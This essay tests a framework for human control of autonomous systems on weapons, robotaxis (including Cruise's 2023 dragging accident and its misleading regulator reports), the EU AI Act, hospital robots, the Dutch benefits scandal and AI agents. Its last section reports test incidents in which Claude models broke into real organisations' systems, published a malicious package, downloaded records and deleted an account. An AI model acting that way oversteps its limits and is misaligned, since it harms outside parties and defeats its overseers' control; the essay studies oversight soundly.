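A badly chosen threshold can do harm. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, and it closed the market early twice in four days, apparently in part because traders rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule. A threshold also can't catch problems that don't affect what it measures. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. The market as a whole hardly moved, so no market-wide halt was triggered.

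### Which of these conditions do autonomous systems meet?

| Condition | Air traffic control | Stock exchange | Autonomous weapon | Hospital delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared live data | Position and height of each aircraft | Orders and trades | The armed force keeps the data secret, and an enemy can jam the link | The hospital and supplier may have the data, but outsiders usually do not |
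| Outside authority to stop it | Yes | Yes | None | Usually none |
| A safe state to stop in | Circling, diverting or landing | A closed market | Returning to base, for some weapons | Standing still, unless it blocks a corridor |
| A limit that a machine can measure | Distance | Price | Area and time, but not whether a target is lawful | Area and speed, but not what a patient needs |

The lack of authority is a political choice that a government could change. Secrecy need not rule out oversight, because the monitor must be outside the chain of command but can still be part of the state. The Dutch public prosecutor already receives After Action Reports, and a body with similar clearance could receive a live feed.

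A safe state is harder to arrange. *Meaningful human command* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. An unarmed drone can fly home when ordered to, but a battery shooting down incoming missiles has no equivalent safe state, because the missiles keep coming when it stops.

Staff in block 2 would also have the same human limits as the operators in block 5. A second person watching the same screen will probably miss many of the same silent faults. The exchanges' solution seems more promising. The institution chooses a few limits that a machine can measure, and a computer independent of the operator checks them and stops the system if it crosses one. This could have caught the drone on its detour through the restricted zone, provided the link held, but it could not have determined whether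 the people behind the rock were lawful targets.

### Do limits and a review make live oversight unnecessary?

Because people are so poor at live supervision, one possible response is to abandon it and rely on setting limits before use and reviewing the results afterwards. US policy on autonomous weapons already leans partly this way. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of control in that policy. One is control that people build into the design, and the other is a "finger on the button", the paper's name for the break-off rule in Directive 3000.09. Gaube and colleagues accept that live oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that developers may need to contain such systems with guardrails before release.

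This view is persuasive where people can undo the harm. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a mortgage, a review next month can still grant it. The view is much less persuasive for a weapon that searches an area for hours, because a later review cannot undo a death.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that neither limits nor review is sufficient. Developers build AI agents to act flexibly, so nobody can list and test every sequence of actions beforehand, and people who look only at an agent's output will miss some of its errors. The paper concludes that people have to assess agents' actions as they happen. The premises are sound, but they establish only that live oversight is needed, not that people can do it. In the experiments, people who could see the code still missed most of the silent defects.

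A stronger reply is that review depends on a record that must be kept while the system is in use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifies that people who review a system's overall performance need a record of its actions as well as its predictions. For a drone, this means recording where it flew and what it fired at, as well as how confident its software was.

Even industries with good records find it difficult to reconstruct what happened after a failure. US regulators needed nearly five months to publish their full account of the 2010 flash crash, and in 2012 they ordered the exchanges to plan a single audit trail covering all of them. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, investigators lost the cockpit recording because the device kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time.

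The people under review should also not control the record. An outside institution could receive a copy as the system runs or, where an enemy might jam the link, hold the key to a sealed recorder. This would be a modest version of block 2 that requires no one to watch a screen, but it would address Verdiesen's worry that nobody can confirm what operators later report.

A record of decisions would not stop any of them, and somebody would still have to read it often enough to limit the harm. Suppose a system makes 500 decisions a day and one in 1,000 seriously harms someone. A monthly review would come after about 15 people had been harmed. A weekly review would reduce that to three or four, if the reviewers recognised the problem the first time they saw it.

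## Does the framework work for driverless vehicles?

The framework's designers suggest also evaluating it on autonomous vehicles. Driverless taxis are a suitable test case because they already carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and one of their accidents is unusually well documented. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes a method for scoring how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated vehicle can exert over it. But nobody seems to have published work applying the nine blocks to driving, so the entries below are a new attempt. Most of them come from the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024).

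| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Block 1, permits: the transport secretary authorises the vehicle and licenses its operator, and the local transport authority consents to the taxi service. | Block 2, in-use regulation: the transport secretary monitors vehicles on the road and can suspend their authorisation. | Block 3, investigation: inspectors look for the causes of accidents, and regulators and courts impose penalties. |
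| Socio-technical | Block 4, operating rules: the company decides when and where to run the service, and trains its staff. | Block 5, remote assistance: staff in a control centre help cars that get into difficulty. | Block 6, incident reports: the company explains what happened. |
| Technical | Block 7, operational limits: the software keeps the car to the places and conditions in its authorisation. | Block 8, onboard monitoring: the car checks its surroundings and its own condition, and stops safely if it cannot continue. | Block 9, data logs: the car records video, sensor data and its own decisions. |

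On paper, every block has an entry, including the two that were empty for autonomous weapons.

Block 5 needs some explanation. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car with a safety driver or a remote driver is therefore not legally autonomous. Unlike the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon, the Act's definition allows remote assistance. A remote assistant sees the car's camera images and can answer queries from its software, suggest a path or instruct it to stay where it is, while the car drives itself.

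In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, helping cars would take up 30% to 80% of each assistant's time. At the top of that range, a car in difficulty would often have to wait for an assistant.

### Who answers for a car with no driver?

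The Act gives responsibility to companies. The "authorised self-driving entity", usually the car's manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test, meaning it can drive itself safely and legally where and when it is authorised to do so. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during journeys. One company can do both jobs.

If a car breaks a traffic rule, the transport secretary can order the entity to prevent a repeat, compensate people or pay a penalty, unless the operator was wholly to blame. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the transport secretary can act without first working out how much each party contributed.

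The tracing condition requires a person who both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it, but a company can meet these duties without one. The Act comes closest to that condition in its rules on information. Regulations may require a company to nominate an individual, who must consent, to be responsible for what it tells the government, but the Act has no equivalent individual for the driving itself. If the company gives misleading safety information or withholds what it must provide, the nominated individual also commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody.

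### Does in-use regulation fill block 2?

The transport secretary must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report every year. There must also be arrangements for identifying individual incidents, finding out why they happened and deciding whether to act. To do this, the secretary can demand documents, require a company to make an employee available for questioning and, with a warrant, search its premises.

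The secretary has broad power to suspend. A single traffic infraction is enough, and so is a suspected one if the secretary intends to investigate. The UK Parliament also allowed the secretary to skip the usual procedure when a suspension is urgent.

This is much more than Verdiesen's literature review found for block 2, but it differs from air traffic control in two ways. First, the regulator can require companies to share data, but the Act does not require a live feed, so the regulator may learn of a problem only from a report. Second, a suspension makes driverless use of the car an offence but does not physically stop the car, so the company has to bring it in. The police have a more direct power, since they can give a car any instruction they could give a driver, provided its equipment can receive it.

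The regulator is independent of the company, but the same minister authorises the cars, monitors them and appoints the accident inspectors, so a suspension may mean admitting that the authorisation was a mistake. However, having one minister responsible for both authorisation and review makes it easier for the results of a review to change the next authorisation, which rarely happens with Dutch military mandates.

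The inspectors' job is to reduce risk, and the Act states that establishing blame or liability is not their purpose. This deals with the conflict between learning and punishment by making different people responsible for each. Prosecutors also generally cannot use a company's statements to the regulator against it, except in cases about false or withheld information and a few similar offences.

### London in late 2026

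Little of this is operating yet. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. No car can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation only in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and it still had to consult on the details of the authorisation process.

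The draft would require cars to drive as safely as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government considers this a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. It looks for five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. An examiner can check most of these on a test drive, as in the observation stage of the Glass Box. Rare failures are harder to find this way because the examiner would have to think of testing for them, for example by checking what the car does after it has hit somebody.

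A separate permit scheme allows companies to start driverless passenger services before the rest of the Act is ready, but London's first robotaxi service does not use it. Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, launched the service in early September with a driver ready to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human, and that the permit scheme had been available since May. For now, block 5 contains a person waiting for a rare failure, a task that people did badly in most of the experiments on supervision.

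Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at Transport for London (TfL), technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. The government grants the permits but needs TfL's consent for a service in London. As of October, TfL had not published its guidance on when it would consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wants the government to hand the licensing power to TfL. For now, TfL has most of its influence in block 1, when it gives or refuses consent. The committee also wants TfL's guidance to require clear plans for sharing data, which would give TfL something to monitor after it consents.

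### What happened in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

The fullest account is a report that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and that Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but they did not interview the regulators, and they left the analysis of the car's engineering to a consulting firm.

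According to Cruise, the car classified the collision as a side impact when it was a frontal one. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a minor collision. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a whole block to find a safe place, but it stopped when it detected interference with a tyre.

According to one employee's meeting notes, however, the "minor collision" label came from remote assistance. If the notes are right, the fault began in block 5, not block 8. Either way, an assistant probably could not have prevented the dragging, because there was so little time. A federal official put the car's speed at about 7.5 miles an hour, or 11 feet a second. At that speed, the car would cover 20 feet in less than two seconds. Even if it accelerated steadily to that speed from a standstill, it would need less than four. According to a colleague's notes, one assistant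 saw the car "already pulling over to the side".

Cruise quickly learned about the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed traces of it that night, and at 3:45 the next morning a director, Matthew Wood, described it in an internal chat channel with 77 employees. By the time Cruise met its regulators that day, more than 100 employees had been told. But senior managers were preoccupied with early news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew this was untrue.

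Cruise planned to play the regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to discuss the dragging only if somebody asked. At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the internet connection kept failing. Wood also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and did not restart it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports.

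California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. The lawyers think Cruise probably played the full video, or tried to, and that connection problems may have kept the DMV from seeing the end. Nobody disputes that Cruise's staff failed to mention the dragging. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, it suspended the driverless permit it had issued to Cruise.

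The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, as part of an agreement with federal prosecutors.

Cruise's fines and settlements were small, totaling about $2.1 million. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle allegations that could have cost it $1.5 million, and California's Public Utilities Commission later settled for $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, and the agreement with prosecutors added $500,000. Losing the permit did the company far more damage. Cruise paused its driverless services everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation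 by several agencies* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Which blocks failed?

| Block | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1, permits | As Cruise read the rules, the DMV required a written description of a crash from companies testing cars, but not from those in commercial service. |
| 2, in-use regulation | NHTSA had the full video within a day, but the fleet kept running until the DMV suspended the permit three weeks later. |
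| 3, investigation | Regulators had to establish what Cruise had left out before they could judge its conduct. |
| 4, operating rules | Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. |
| 5, remote assistance | Assistants saw the accident, but almost certainly too late to prevent the dragging. |
| 6, incident reports | The staff who briefed regulators did not explain the dragging, and some did not know about it. |
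| 7, operational limits | The software allowed a car to pull over after any collision it classed as minor. |
| 8, onboard monitoring | The car misclassified the impact and moved with a person underneath it. |
| 9, data logs | The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anybody until 6:28. |

Most of this table reorganizes what the lawyers or Cruise's engineers had already found, and it is easy to find a fault for every block after an accident. The logs in block 9 themselves worked rather well. Cruise had a complete recording within five hours, but people mishandled it.

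Block 2 draws attention to a decision that the lawyers recorded but did not assess, because the safety of the cars was outside their remit. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

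The data could not show that either. According to Cruise, this was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen independently, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. Someone had to decide how much risk to accept despite this uncertainty, and Cruise, which stood to lose money from a pause, made that decision alone. A regulator with the British powers could have suspended the fleet on suspicion if it knew about the dragging.

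The framework is less helpful in explaining why the regulators did not know. Block 6 covers only the operators' account, but at Cruise the assistants who saw the accident were in Arizona, and other people spoke to the regulators. The chief legal officer, who attended the DMV meeting, says he did not know about the dragging at the time. A paralegal who also did not know about it drafted the first report to NHTSA. The information got lost between the people in block 5 and the people speaking for the company. The grid has no place for anyone in between, or for the pressure of bad headlines, which the lawyers considered important. Rasmussen's model would have been a better guide here.

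The grid also lacks links between forums. Cruise's employees say they showed San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies the full video on 3 October, without connection problems, and discussed the dragging with them. If any of those agencies had been required to inform the DMV, Cruise's silence would have mattered much less. A similar link was missing at Walkerton. The UK Parliament has provided for the link missing in the Cruise case by allowing the transport secretary to make regulations requiring the police and TfL to report incidents involving automated vehicles.

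British law would also have treated Cruise's written reports more severely. Leaving out that the car had dragged the woman would probably have counted as giving misleading safety information, and if Cruise had nominated somebody to be responsible for that information, that person could have gone to prison. The offence with a 14-year maximum sentence would not have applied to the woman's injuries, because she was hurt before Cruise wrote the reports.

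### From missions to a continuous service

An army can order its soldiers to explain their actions, and its commanders can order a weapon back to base. Nobody has that authority over both a taxi company and the people trying to deal with its cars. At the scene in San Francisco, the emergency crew had to tell Cruise's remote assistants several times to keep the car where it was. Licences, legal notices and police powers have to take the place of a chain of command, so they need to be in place before an accident happens.

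Private companies also have trade secrets. The Act makes it an offence for anyone who obtains information under its regulatory powers to pass it on without permission or other legal authority. This may encourage companies to be frank with the regulator, but it could also prevent an injured person or a local council from seeing the evidence.

Passengers who distrust driverless cars can travel another way, but people crossing the road cannot avoid them, and permits do not depend on their consent. The woman in San Francisco, for example, had not ordered a taxi. The Act provides two partial substitutes for consent. The government must consult organisations that represent road users when it prepares the safety principles, and it can order companies to compensate road users, even for inconvenience or annoyance. Compensation could cover the delayed buses and blocked emergency crews that worried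 the London committee, but it would do little for a patient whose ambulance arrived late.

A taxi service has no mission whose end would prompt a review, so reviews have to happen on a schedule or after an incident. The annual report that the Act requires would be far too slow by itself, because a company might change its cars' software many times in a year.

Those software changes are probably the biggest difference from the military case. A company can update every car overnight, which may introduce the same new fault across the whole fleet, but it can remove a fault just as quickly. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars by changing their software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like the one in October. The British Act makes the self-driving entity responsible for ensuring that a car still passes the test, and leaves regulations to specify which updates need prior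 approval. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms.

If Cruise had needed approval for every update, its cars could have dragged another person while the regulator reviewed the fix. A compromise would let companies immediately release updates that restrict what a car does, but require approval for updates that let it do anything new. However, it is not always clear which updates are restrictions. For example, an update that keeps a car still after a collision would stop it from dragging anybody, but might also make it block an ambulance.

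## Does the framework work in hospitals and public services?

Unlike a robotaxi company, which builds its organisation around its cars, a hospital or benefits office exists long before it buys an AI system, and its staff already owe duties to other people. A radiologist who reads head scans with an AI tool owes each patient a duty of care that the hospital cannot cancel, and answers to a professional board as well as an employer. A benefits caseworker's main duty is to apply the law. The governance layer should therefore be stronger here than it is for weapons.

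In Europe, the AI Act adds further duties. In the text the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024, most of them concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices and probably the head scan tool. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives essential public benefits and who must pay them back.

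The organisation that uses a system is its deployer. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A government agency that builds a system for its own use is therefore both provider and deployer.

### The AI Act in nine blocks

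| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Block 1: public bodies assess the system's impact on fundamental rights (Article 27). | Block 2: a market surveillance authority investigates systems that it has reason to think risky (Article 79). | Block 3: providers report serious incidents to the authority (Article 73), and anyone can complain to it (Article 85). |
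| Socio-technical | Block 4: the deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). | Block 5: the deployer monitors the system and suspends its use if it may be dangerous (Article 26). | Block 6: the deployer explains individual decisions to the people they affect (Article 86). |
| Technical | Block 7: the provider manages foreseeable risks (Article 9) and designs the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14). | Block 8: the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance (Article 72). | Block 9: the system records events (Article 12), and the deployer keeps the logs for at least six months (Article 26). |

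Almost none of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties in Articles 8 to 27 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products. The articles on monitoring and incident reports apply earlier, from 2 August 2026, but they cover little until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect.

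The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Without meeting the new duties, a benefits agency could therefore keep using an old risk model for more than three years, and a private hospital could keep using an old diagnostic tool indefinitely.

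### Which blocks does the Act leave thin?

Block 2 is the least developed. The provider monitors its own product and the deployer monitors its own use of it, but no outside body has to monitor each high-risk system routinely. The market surveillance authority has strong powers, but somebody must first give it a reason to investigate. It can then demand training data, and even source code if other methods fail, and it can order a company to withdraw a system. Under Article 82 it must also order action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

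Block 1 is weaker than it appears. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, a public body must write an assessment describing how it will use the system, whom this is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain, and then notify the authority of the results. The article does not require the authority to approve the assessment, or the public body to consult the people affected. It covers only the uses in Annex III, so a hospital probably does not have to do this assessment for its head scan tool.

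Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, notes that the European Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment to the European Commission's original proposal. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states can demand stricter scrutiny before a public body uses a system. If that is right, a country could require prior approval, or a hearing for the people affected.

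The duties in blocks 4 and 5 are more detailed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. In the experiments on overseers, people still followed faulty advice when they were aware of the fault.

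Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, a person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Article 14 provides for handover and error detection but does not require anyone to check for synergy. A hospital could therefore comply even if its radiologists made the tool's results worse by overturning correct ones.

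The European Commission's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" ought to include enough time for each scan, but the article sets no minimum. The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Block 3 depends heavily on providers reporting their own failures. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 if somebody died. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits these reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A missed haemorrhage would come under the medical device rules, but if a tool missed more haemorrhages in one ethnic group, the provider might also have to report that under the AI Act. An authority that receives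 such a report must inform the bodies that protect those rights.

### What may a hospital robot do?

Many of these duties might not apply to the delivery robot that drove through an isolation ward. As *ARC* points out, working near patients does not by itself make a robot high-risk under the Act. If the robot does qualify as high-risk machinery, the 2026 amendment removes it from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's articles on design, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but the list does not include Article 26, so the hospital would have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, might still require it to do so.

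*ARC*, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, proposes a separate decision about each place where a robot works. It has three layers:

| ARC layer | What it asks | Who decides | Place in the nine-block framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Does the AI model respect physical safety limits? | An AI laboratory or a group that runs benchmarks | Technical layer, before use |
| System certification | Can the whole robot cope with this kind of work? | An independent review body | Technical layer, before use |
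| Operational authorisation | May this robot do this task at this site? | The site's operator and a named responsible person | Mainly block 1, with checks during use |

*ARC* has as many layers as the nine-block framework but divides them on a different basis. Its layers are more like a series of checks that a robot has to pass. Model validation and system certification would both belong to the nine-block framework's technical layer, because both examine the machine. Only authorisation involves the institution, and no layer tests whether the staff have the skill or time to supervise.

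The proposal separates capability from permission, which depends on the task, the site and the people nearby. If a care home resident says, "Give me my insulin," a robot that can hand over a syringe should recognise that doing so is outside its authority, refuse politely, call a nurse and record the request.

Each grant of authorisation covers one robot doing one kind of task at one site, so the same robot might work alone in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home. Closer contact with people also lowers the limit on autonomy. A robot that physically helps a patient always needs live supervision, and in clinical procedures it can only be an instrument used by qualified staff.

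A new grant of autonomy is provisional. For a robot that delivers meals in a care home, *ARC* suggests at least 400 hours of supervised work with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss. The robot must also follow a set procedure in at least 98% of cases where something goes wrong: secure what it is holding, announce the problem, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If its performance later falls below the required level, the grant lapses and the robot drops one level of autonomy without anyone having to notice the problem and decide to act, as with trading halts.

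The limit allows only one intervention in 400 hours, and 400 hours is too short to establish a rate that low. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs twice the permitted number would average two in that time, but would still have about a 41% chance, e⁻²(1 + 2), of needing no more than one. Staff would also have a reason not to record a second intervention, because they would know that recording it could lose them the grant.

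*ARC* handles averages better than the example of the drone that attacked three people behind a rock, because a high average cannot make up for a score below a required minimum. *ARC*'s hypothetical meal robot has a weighted average of 857 across eight abilities but scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750. The certifier therefore gives it only a conditional result.

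In the isolation ward case, *ARC* would have required someone to decide what the robot could do in that hospital. But a grant covering the whole hospital might still have allowed the robot into the ward, so the outcome depends largely on how narrowly the grant defines the site. The operator who wants the robot also helps decide whether to authorise it, and *ARC* does not specify who should supervise that decision.

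*ARC* reports no trial of the three layers together, and the scores in its care home example are invented. Wybe Labs, the company behind the proposal, also wrote the certification and authorisation schemes, both of which are still drafts. The main measurements come from Google DeepMind's tests, in which leading AI models from 2025 broke physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time. These results are a good reason to want more checks on robots, but they don't show that the proposed checks work.

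### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

*ARC* and the AI Act both add institutional decisions where there were too few, but the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal happened even though there were enough institutions.

Dutch parents could claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office paid it in advance and checked the claims later. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their own share in full might have to repay the whole year's allowance.

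Suppose, using invented figures, childcare cost €11,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents could prove they had paid €900 of their €1,000 share. Under a proportional rule, they would keep 10,900/11,000 of the allowance and repay about €91. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed the full €10,000, about 110 times as much.

In 2013, news of a benefits fraud by a Bulgarian gang led politicians to demand a tougher approach. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, the benefits office sometimes stopped payments to all parents who used it. The office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or pursued them too harshly, and many fell deep into debt.

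Software was partly responsible. A risk model selected applications for staff to check by hand. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. The regulator found this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. But the repayment rule did not come from the software, and some of the worst cases began with investigators' suspicions about a childminding agency.

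In December 2020 the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") blamed institutions at every level, including parliament. Parliament had passed a law that left little room for exceptions in cases of hardship, and ministers had pressed for results in fighting fraud. The benefits office had applied the rule without regard to individual circumstances, and the country's highest general administrative court had upheld it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2024 a broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), again found that all three branches of the state had failed.

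Most of the nine blocks would have been filled. Block 1 had a statute and a political mandate, block 3 had courts that could overturn decisions, and block 5 had caseworkers who reviewed the applications the model selected. Checking the model against the office's own repayment decisions (block 8) could have made it look successful, because those decisions applied the same harsh rule. The scandal is a real example of the objection that a chain that faithfully passes on institutional reasons will also pass on bad ones.

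A defender of the framework could reply that blocks 6 and 9 worked poorly. The office often failed to tell parents what they had done wrong, and some who later asked for their files received blacked-out pages. Better records and explanations would have helped parents who had paid in full but did not know which receipt was missing, though not those who were €100 short, because the court would have upheld the repayment even with a perfect file.

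### Would the AI Act have detected it?

The Act would probably have exposed the use of nationality. A proper rights assessment should have identified it, and under Article 77 the data protection authority could have obtained documents and asked for tests of the model. Parents could have used Article 86 to demand the main reasons for a decision.

The repayment rule would have been much harder to address. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reduce through design or technical information, and no redesign of the model would have changed the law. A caseworker could have overridden the model's choice of whom to check, but anyone who came under suspicion in another way would still have faced the same rule. An agency that built its own model would also have had to report its own breaches. Article 82 allows action against a system that violates people's rights even if it complies with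 the Act, but not against the statute behind the system.

### A forum for the people affected

The parents could already appeal to the courts or complain to the National Ombudsman, so requiring a forum in block 3 that is open to the people affected by decisions might have added little. In August 2017 the Ombudsman reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families in one fraud investigation and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, had recommended the same in an internal memo that March, but managers set it aside. Most of the families waited more than two years for compensation.

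| Institution | Could parents approach it directly? | Did it look for patterns across cases? | Could it stop the repayments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative courts | Yes | Mostly not, because they judged individual appeals | Yes |
| National Ombudsman | Yes | Yes | No, it could only recommend |
| Parliament | Only by contacting members or petitioning | Yes, but it relied on ministers for information | Yes, by changing the law |

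None of these bodies combined direct access, a view of the whole pattern and the power to stop the harm. The court also had more freedom than it used. In October 2019 it changed its reading of the law to allow proportional repayments, and it later admitted it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

The framework would therefore need a stricter condition in block 3 to detect a wrong aim. The forum would have to accept complaints from the people affected, compare them, and judge the rule itself as well as its application. It would also need the power to halt the harm while it investigates, and the right to a public answer from the minister by a fixed date.

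Block 2 could supply the forum with evidence. For every case, an independent body could calculate the ratio of the amount reclaimed to the amount in doubt. In the invented example, €10,000 was reclaimed and €100 was in doubt, so the ratio is 100. A computer could flag every case with a ratio above two without judging whether anyone had committed fraud. However, politicians who wanted a tough policy would have had little reason to ask for this figure, so the people who bear the consequences should have a say in what the monitor measures.

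Critics could reasonably object that such a forum would have too much power, because fraudsters could use it to delay repayments and because elected politicians, not claimants, should decide the purpose of a benefits law. The forum could limit the delay by suspending only the disproportionate part of a demand. In the example, the office could collect €91 at once but would have to wait for the other €9,909. Parliament would keep the final say, but it would have to consider the cases before deciding. If it still preferred the harsh rule, parents would depend on a court willing to protect their fundamental rights.

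Hospitals have one advantage over the benefits office, because a doctor who believes that a protocol will harm a patient has a professional duty to depart from it and explain why. A caseworker who made an exception for a family would have been breaking the law as the office and the highest court then understood it.

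## Does the framework work for general-purpose AI agents?

The nine-block framework depends on knowing facts such as which system is in use, what it is for and when its use began. A hospital or a benefits office knows these things about a system it has bought. The framework's designers had weapons in mind, and a weapon has a mission with limits, an armed force that deploys it, and a launch and an impact. A general-purpose AI agent may have none of these. It is a language model that selects which tools to use at each step, such as a web browser or a command line. Copies of one model may be booking a holiday, rewriting a bank's software and answering a shop's email at the same time.

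### Tests that reached the real internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during exercises that Anthropic runs to test a model's hacking ability before release. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information from another machine. An outside partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

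| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four separate runs, it attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. It downloaded user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account. |
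| An internal research model | It broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up, and later broke into an outsider's machine. |

The damage could have been worse. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, and the repository removed the package within an hour. The research model probably stopped by luck, because it stopped in only about 5% of replays from the same point.

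In the Opus 4.6 case, the model issued a command to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. The usual worry is the opposite, that a machine will keep going when people try to stop it.

Comparison with the drone makes the missing mission boundary easier to recognise. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, so the models had no defined area of operation. They had executive autonomy over the means, and their runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave them a long time to look for means. Mythos 5 spent part of its run searching for money to pay for a phone number, which whoever wrote the exercise had probably not thought to forbid.

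### Did the models respond to the facts?

Anthropic then did something that nobody can do with a real drone flight. Its researchers took the recorded runs, changed what the model saw just before an important step, and let it continue. This amounts to a test of the tracking condition, which requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant facts or reasons change. The results for Opus 4.7 were:

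| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
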